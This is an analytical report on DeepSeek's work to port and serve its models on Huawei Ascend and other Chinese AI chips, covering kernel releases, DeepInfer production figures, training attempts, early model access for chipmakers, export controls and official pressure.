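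The release is the best evidence so far that people outside Huawei can write fast kernels for Ascend, but DeepSeek was an unusual outsider. According to DeepSeek, Huawei's team held nothing back in helping it, and the two companies were jointly developing a system of 128 linked Ascend 950 cards. A small company without help from Huawei's engineers would be a harder test, though it would now have good examples to start from.

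DeepSeek also said that the libraries came close to the hardware's limit in several key tests. This is plausible for individual kernels, but a matrix multiplication can run near the limit while the service around it is much slower because the chips spend time waiting for each other.

Three weeks later, Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, judged Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They ran small test programs on an Ascend 950PR, the cheaper counterpart of the 950DT, with 28 cores for matrix arithmetic and 128 GB of memory. In one test, each copy of a program reads a value from memory that gives the address of the next value, so the chip can't fetch anything in advance. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies running, 182 with 56, and 391 with 64. The chip has 56 vector cores, which handle the arithmetic outside matrix multiplication,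 so eight of the 64 copies probably had to wait for others to finish. Shan and Patel used similar tests to work out which cores are on each of the chip's two dies and which cores share memory connections.

These measurements describe the chip more than its software. They help kernel writers decide how to divide up the work, and they show that outsiders could program an Ascend chip at a low level and get consistent results. They don't show whether the whole ecosystem is mature. Shan and Patel also noted that Huawei makes many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, although some may exist only for testing. Kernel writers may have to retune their settings for each variant. Shan and Patel expected DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's platform in 2027 or 2028, which implies that it wasn't yet doing so in October 2026. A shortage of chips may explain that just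 as well as the state of the software does.

### DeepInfer and production traffic

DeepSeek first published DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its own services, on 20 October 2026, with support for Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it released the production code it used to serve V4.1 Flash, a later model, on Ascend. Over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user's answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

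In September 2025 Huawei had claimed under 30 milliseconds per token for V3.2-Exp, which is at least 33 tokens a second (1 ÷ 0.030). DeepInfer's figure is about four times as fast, but the software did not necessarily improve fourfold. Several other things had changed:

- **The model.** V4.1 Flash belongs to a lighter line (April's V4-Flash was less than half the size of V3.2-Exp), and it uses a different kind of attention.
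- **The chip.** DeepSeek used the Ascend 950DT, which wasn't available in September 2025.
- **Guessing ahead.** DeepInfer includes speculative decoding, of which multi-token prediction is one form. Huawei didn't say whether it had used this in 2025.

The waits for the first token are even less comparable, because most of the input to DeepInfer came from the cache. Processing all 98,000 tokens in 277 milliseconds would require a speed of about 350,000 tokens a second. If the cache supplied 95% of them, for instance, the chips had to process only about 4,900. Huawei's claim of under 2 seconds may have been for a prompt with no cached text.

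The caching is also a sign of progress, since it was off in both Chinese ports of V3.2-Exp. DeepInfer ran it on Ascend for a large number of real users. This is strong evidence on the production test, although the figures are DeepSeek's own and cover only two hours.

In a statement carried in 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, DeepSeek said that its latency and cost on Ascend were in the first tier worldwide. It calculated that each Ascend card earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) put this at about a third of what the best Nvidia-class chips earn. In October, DeepSeek had reported $38 an hour per GPU, presumably for Nvidia's chips, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). By that figure, an Ascend card earned nearly half as much.

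A third to a half is roughly what one would expect from the hardware if the software were good on both chips. The analyst Ryan Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about twice the memory and memory speed of a 950DT, and about five times the raw computing power. His *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) puts the GB300's inference throughput at 2.9 to 3.3 times that of the 950DT. So DeepSeek's software was probably not wasting much of the chip's capacity. The comparison is rough because revenue also depends on how busy the cards are and how much of the input is cached, which DeepSeek charges less for. The claim about cost can't be checked without knowing what an Ascend card costs to buy and run.

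The public version of DeepInfer includes only part of the service. It offers offline inference, in which a user runs a batch of prompts from a script, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. It runs only V4.1 Flash, and only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950. Owners of the older Ascend servers that ran V3.2-Exp still depend on SGLang and vLLM-Ascend.

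DeepSeek's September libraries were for Ascend, so owners of Cambricon chips also have to look elsewhere. Cambricon doesn't seem to have a public equivalent of DeepInfer or of SemiAnalysis's measurements. Cunningham estimates that the company shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025, so its customers may well run large services on them, but the only public evidence is of a working port.

### Training

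In August 2025, six weeks before V3.2-Exp, Olcott and Wu (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* that DeepSeek had delayed its next model, R2, after failing to train it on Ascend. They cited three unnamed people, who said that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, according to a passage quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

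Training is harder than inference partly because thousands of chips must exchange updates to the weights at every step. One slow or broken machine can hold up all the others, whereas a failed inference server interrupts only some users. A small numerical error can also spoil weeks of training.

In June 2026, a team that included Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutes said it had completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. In post-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and do particular tasks after it has been pre-trained on a huge amount of text. The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, which takes far more memory and communication than adjusting a small part of the model. The news came from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, and *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) gives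 no duration, speed or test scores. Feng wrote that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but struggled with training. The project is evidence that a large post-training job can be completed on Ascend, but pre-training takes much more computation.

DeepSeek may also have used Ascend for part of V4's original training. Cunningham notes that Reuters reported this and that Huawei didn't say which stage was involved. It could have been reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which most of the time goes to generating answers for a program to score. That work is mostly inference, and Ascend is much better at inference than at training.

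The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from the delivery company Meituan. It said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips without ever returning to an earlier saved version. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and was trained on over 35 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan didn't name the chips but said they had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800, which led Cunningham to suspect Huawei's older 910B or something similar. He found Meituan's claim technically feasible. Meituan didn't publish the training time, the failure rate or how much of the chips' computing power it had used, so outsiders can't tell how efficient the run was.

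The gap remains largest in efficiency. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as an Ascend 910C or 950DT, and about three times as much inference as a 950DT. Some of this is due to the hardware, since training depends more on raw arithmetic. The rest comes from communication delays, failures and recovery time, which better software could reduce. In August 2026, he thought DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, still kept their most important training runs on Nvidia chips. The following month, DeepSeek released Ascend kernels for training, which remove one obstacle, but the announcement doesn't mention a completed pre-training run.

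## How Chinese labs and chipmakers came to work together

By late 2026 DeepSeek was writing its own kernels for Ascend with help from Huawei's engineers. How closely it was working with the chipmakers in September 2025 is less clear, because none of the companies described how they prepared the V3.2-Exp ports. The main clue is how quickly the ports appeared.

### Who had the model before its release

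Cambricon announced its port four minutes after DeepSeek announced the model, according to the blog post *DeepSeek-V3.2实验版发布,国产芯片Day0适配,API大幅降价!*. Cambricon's own announcement about *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* confirms the date but gives no time, so the four-minute figure depends on the blog post. DeepSeek may also have put the weights online shortly before it announced the model.

Whatever the exact interval, Cambricon must have received the design of DeepSeek Sparse Attention before it became public on 29 September, and almost certainly some version of the weights to test with. The model is a download of nearly 700 GB, and fetching it in four minutes would take a connection of about 3 GB a second. Cambricon's engineers had also written kernels in two languages, run the model on four servers and recorded its answers, which was at least several days of work. The same reasoning applies to Huawei,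 whose kernels worked in two inference frameworks on the first day.

This is a strong inference, but neither chipmaker said when it got the model, what it received or on what terms. Cambricon credited its speed to long work on its software ecosystem. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how the company knew what code to write.

The evidence for the Nvidia version is more direct. The vLLM team had evidently tested the model before the release, because its first accuracy checks used "a previous version of the model weights". The team listed 22 contributors, seven of them from Nvidia, and thanked DeepSeek's leadership for its "trust and support". It didn't say when the Nvidia engineers joined or whether they had the weights themselves. Still, DeepSeek clearly hadn't reserved early access for Chinese companies.

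Labs commonly show new models to the leading chipmakers before release, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026). A modest interpretation of the joint launch is that DeepSeek had started to treat Huawei and Cambricon as labs already treated Nvidia, which was still a big step up for both companies. Some outlets drew a broader conclusion. Tom's Hardware called the launch the clearest sign yet that Chinese firms were taking Beijing's demands for AI sovereignty seriously.

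### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek's clearest early case of same-day cooperation with a chipmaker was with AMD, an American company. In its instructions for V3, the model it released in December 2024, DeepSeek wrote that it had achieved "Day-One support" in collaboration with AMD's team. For Ascend, it wrote only that MindIE, Huawei's inference framework, had successfully adapted the 16-bit version. The blog's copy of these instructions has no date, and DeepSeek may have added the Ascend section after the release.

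Huawei rushed its first large deployment of DeepSeek's models. *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (Cailianshe, 2026) recounts it from a book on Ascend by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University. On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, Huawei's leaders decided to support DeepSeek's models on Huawei Cloud. By the second day of the Lunar New Year, engineers from both companies had V3 and R1 running on more than 3,000 Ascend chips. The book seems favourable to Huawei, so some details may be embellished, but in its account Huawei hadn't planned for DeepSeek's success and was reacting to it.

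By August 2025, DeepSeek was taking Chinese chips into account before they were on sale. When it released V3.1 on 21 August, it said the model used a format called UE8M0 FP8, then commented that the format was "designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips", as translated in Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*.

UE8M0 is an eight-bit format for the scale factors that accompany blocks of eight-bit numbers. All eight bits store an exponent, so every scale factor is a power of two, such as 0.25 or 8. A chip can apply such a factor by adding to each number's exponent, which needs simpler circuits than full multiplication. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also support these scale factors, so the format wasn't unique to Chinese hardware.

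Analysts and industry insiders told the South China Morning Post that the change showed a new level of coordination between Chinese labs and chipmakers. Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) argued that the markets had misunderstood the comment. As the title suggests, DeepSeek may have been telling chipmakers what it wanted them to support, which requires much less cooperation than designing something together. DeepSeek didn't name a chipmaker or say whether it meant training or inference. The V3.2-Exp port on Ascend five weeks later used INT8, so the format did little for it.

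Raschka argued in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp to prepare the ecosystem for V3.2, which came out on 1 December 2025 with the same architecture. Raschka had no inside information, but the explanation fits the "experimental" label and the timing. If so, all chipmakers, Chinese or not, had two months to improve their kernels before the main release.

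DeepSeek apparently favoured Chinese chipmakers with V4. In February 2026, two unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a several-week head start and had not shown the model to Nvidia or AMD. DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's engineers. Reuters couldn't establish why DeepSeek had done this, and DeepSeek and Huawei didn't respond to its questions. The report came two months before the model's release on 24 April, so Nvidia and AMD may have received it later.

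Moore Threads joined Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon in supporting V4 on the first day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If Reuters' sources were right, missing the head start did little harm to Nvidia but more to AMD, whose port was very slow at first. This may be because far more outside developers write software for Nvidia's chips.

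A head start may also matter less over time. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that AI coding tools had cut the work of making software run well on a chip "from months to weeks". As porting software gets easier, same-day support becomes weaker evidence that a lab and a chipmaker work closely together.

### Scarce chips

DeepSeek's clearest reason to work with Huawei was that it couldn't get enough chips. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's best chips to China. In August 2025 it licensed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, on condition that Nvidia give the US government 15% of the revenue, Fortune (2025) reported. By February 2026 it was still unclear whether DeepSeek had permission to buy any.

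After V4's release, DeepSeek said on its API page that a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting its V4-Pro service. It expected to cut the model's price sharply once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 systems in volume in the second half of 2026, according to Cailianshe. This is good evidence of motive because DeepSeek itself directly connects its supply problem to Huawei. The statement came more than half a year after V3.2-Exp, but export controls were already in force in 2025.

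The statement also suggests that cost mattered, mostly because of the shortage. More chips would let DeepSeek serve more users and charge less, even if Ascend chips delivered no more computing power per yuan than Nvidia chips.

### Official pressure

Several accounts connect the ports to a Chinese government order. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the ports came after an order to Chinese AI companies "not to use Nvidia chips". The order journalists reported that month covered only one chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told companies to stop testing it and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

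The RTX Pro 6000D is a workstation chip that can also be used for AI, and several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The confusion about the order's scope probably began with the *Financial Times*, which first wrote that it covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips and then removed the word. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) notes the correction and names ByteDance and Alibaba among the recipients. Neither article mentions DeepSeek. The regulator didn't publish the order, so these accounts rely on unnamed sources.

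The order was one of several measures. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade policy whose list now runs to May 2026, includes these:

| Date | Reported Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | Discouraged the use of certain foreign AI chips |
| 17 September 2025 | Banned technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D |
| 5 November 2025 | Banned foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres |
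| 14 January 2026 | Restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 |
| 20 May 2026 | Restricted imports of the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming chip |

The September order does not explain the V3.2-Exp ports well, because it came less than two weeks before the release and DeepSeek had already made its remark about domestic chips in August. Earlier pressure is a more plausible explanation. The most specific evidence that DeepSeek itself was pressured is the *Financial Times* report, also based on unnamed sources, that the authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's chips for R2. For V4, Bajarin, an outside analyst, guessed that shutting out Nvidia and AMD was probably part of a government strategy.

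Pressure from Chinese officials and US export controls also reinforced each other. A lab that expects Washington to cut off its supply of US chips, or Beijing to forbid buying them, has reason to prepare a second platform even if nobody orders it to.

### What the chipmakers gained

Shan and Patel described the relationship as a trade. DeepSeek couldn't buy enough computing power for its models, and Huawei needed a leading lab to prove that its chips could train or run the best models. (Huawei has its own Pangu models, but Shan and Patel didn't count the team behind them as a frontier lab.) DeepSeek's popularity made it an excellent showcase. By February 2026, people had downloaded its models more than 75 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for open models.

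DeepSeek could also lift share prices. Geopolitechs reported that more than 2,800 Chinese stocks rose after the remark about V3.1's number format, although the remark named no company. Cambricon is listed in Shanghai, so it had a good reason to announce its V3.2-Exp port within minutes and leave the missing features for later. This incentive is also a reason to be cautious about such announcements, because chipmakers gain from the headline even if few customers use the port.

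According to Cailianshe, Huawei opened Ascend C's programming interface and the chip's low-level instructions to the TileLang work for DeepSeek's September 2026 release of Ascend kernels. Chipmakers normally keep such details private, and without them DeepSeek could hardly have built a compiler that produces fast code.

### The reported Ascend cluster and V5

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The cluster would be one of the largest known groups of Huawei AI chips. It would fill only part of the site, which would eventually draw about a gigawatt.

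This was still a plan in September 2026, and Huawei may struggle to deliver the chips. A shortage of parts, including high-end memory, had limited that year's production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands of chips, and Huawei had other customers to supply. Filling DeepSeek's order could take more than a year, according to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). If Huawei made 400,000 chips in a year, for example, DeepSeek's order would take 40% of them.

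In the second report, on 3 November 2026, Cailianshe wrote that DeepSeek planned to pre-train V5, its next large model, on Ascend chips, citing several people in the industry. Other outlets specified the Ascend 950 and the year 2027, but these details are less certain. 金融界's *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026) attributes them to another outlet, Caiwen, in a notice that it labels as AI-generated. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, repeats them, while TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) includes neither.

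The two plans don't fully match. Bloomberg's sources said in September that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the 950DT, although Huawei had designed the chip partly for training. DeepSeek may have changed its mind, it may intend to train V5 on other chips in the 950 family, or one of the reports may be wrong.

Meituan says it has already pre-trained LongCat 2.0 on domestic chips, which Cailianshe overlooked when it wrote that DeepSeek's V5 would be the first test of whether a top Chinese model could be pre-trained on them. V5 would still be an important case after DeepSeek's failure with R2.

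### Nvidia chips at DeepSeek

DeepSeek had not stopped using Nvidia chips by December 2026. A senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip, in a cluster in mainland China. This would appear to break US export rules. The official also said that DeepSeek might remove technical traces of the American chips and planned to claim publicly that it had used Huawei's.

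The official offered no public proof, and the US government has an interest in showing that Chinese labs depend on American chips. But the claim is plausible, given DeepSeek's reported return to Nvidia for training after R2. If the official was right, DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's chips and then gave Huawei the head start in running it. A lab with some Nvidia chips, but too few to serve all its users, could reasonably do both.

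DeepInfer supports both Blackwell and the Ascend 950. DeepSeek must have had access to some Blackwell chips to test the code, though it could have rented them outside China. In October 2026 DeepSeek said that a single cluster running DeepInfer was handling 155 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). DeepSeek didn't say which chips were in that cluster, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the work ran on Ascend.

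### Other Chinese labs

DeepSeek had an unusually close relationship with Huawei, but other labs' models also ran early on Chinese chips. Zhipu released GLM-4.6 the day after V3.2-Exp and said the model already ran on chips from Cambricon and Moore Threads. Cambricon says it supports all the mainstream open models, which is plausible because a chipmaker can port a model without the lab's help once the weights are public.

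Labs differed more in how much they relied on Chinese chips. In September 2025, the regulator told Alibaba and other companies to cancel orders for Nvidia's workstation chip, so Alibaba was still trying to buy from Nvidia when DeepSeek was preparing V3.2-Exp. Moonshot, in Cunningham's view, still relied on Nvidia for its most important training, while Meituan had gone further than DeepSeek in using Chinese chips with LongCat 2.0. None of the three is known to have published as large a kernel library for a Chinese chip as DeepSeek did.
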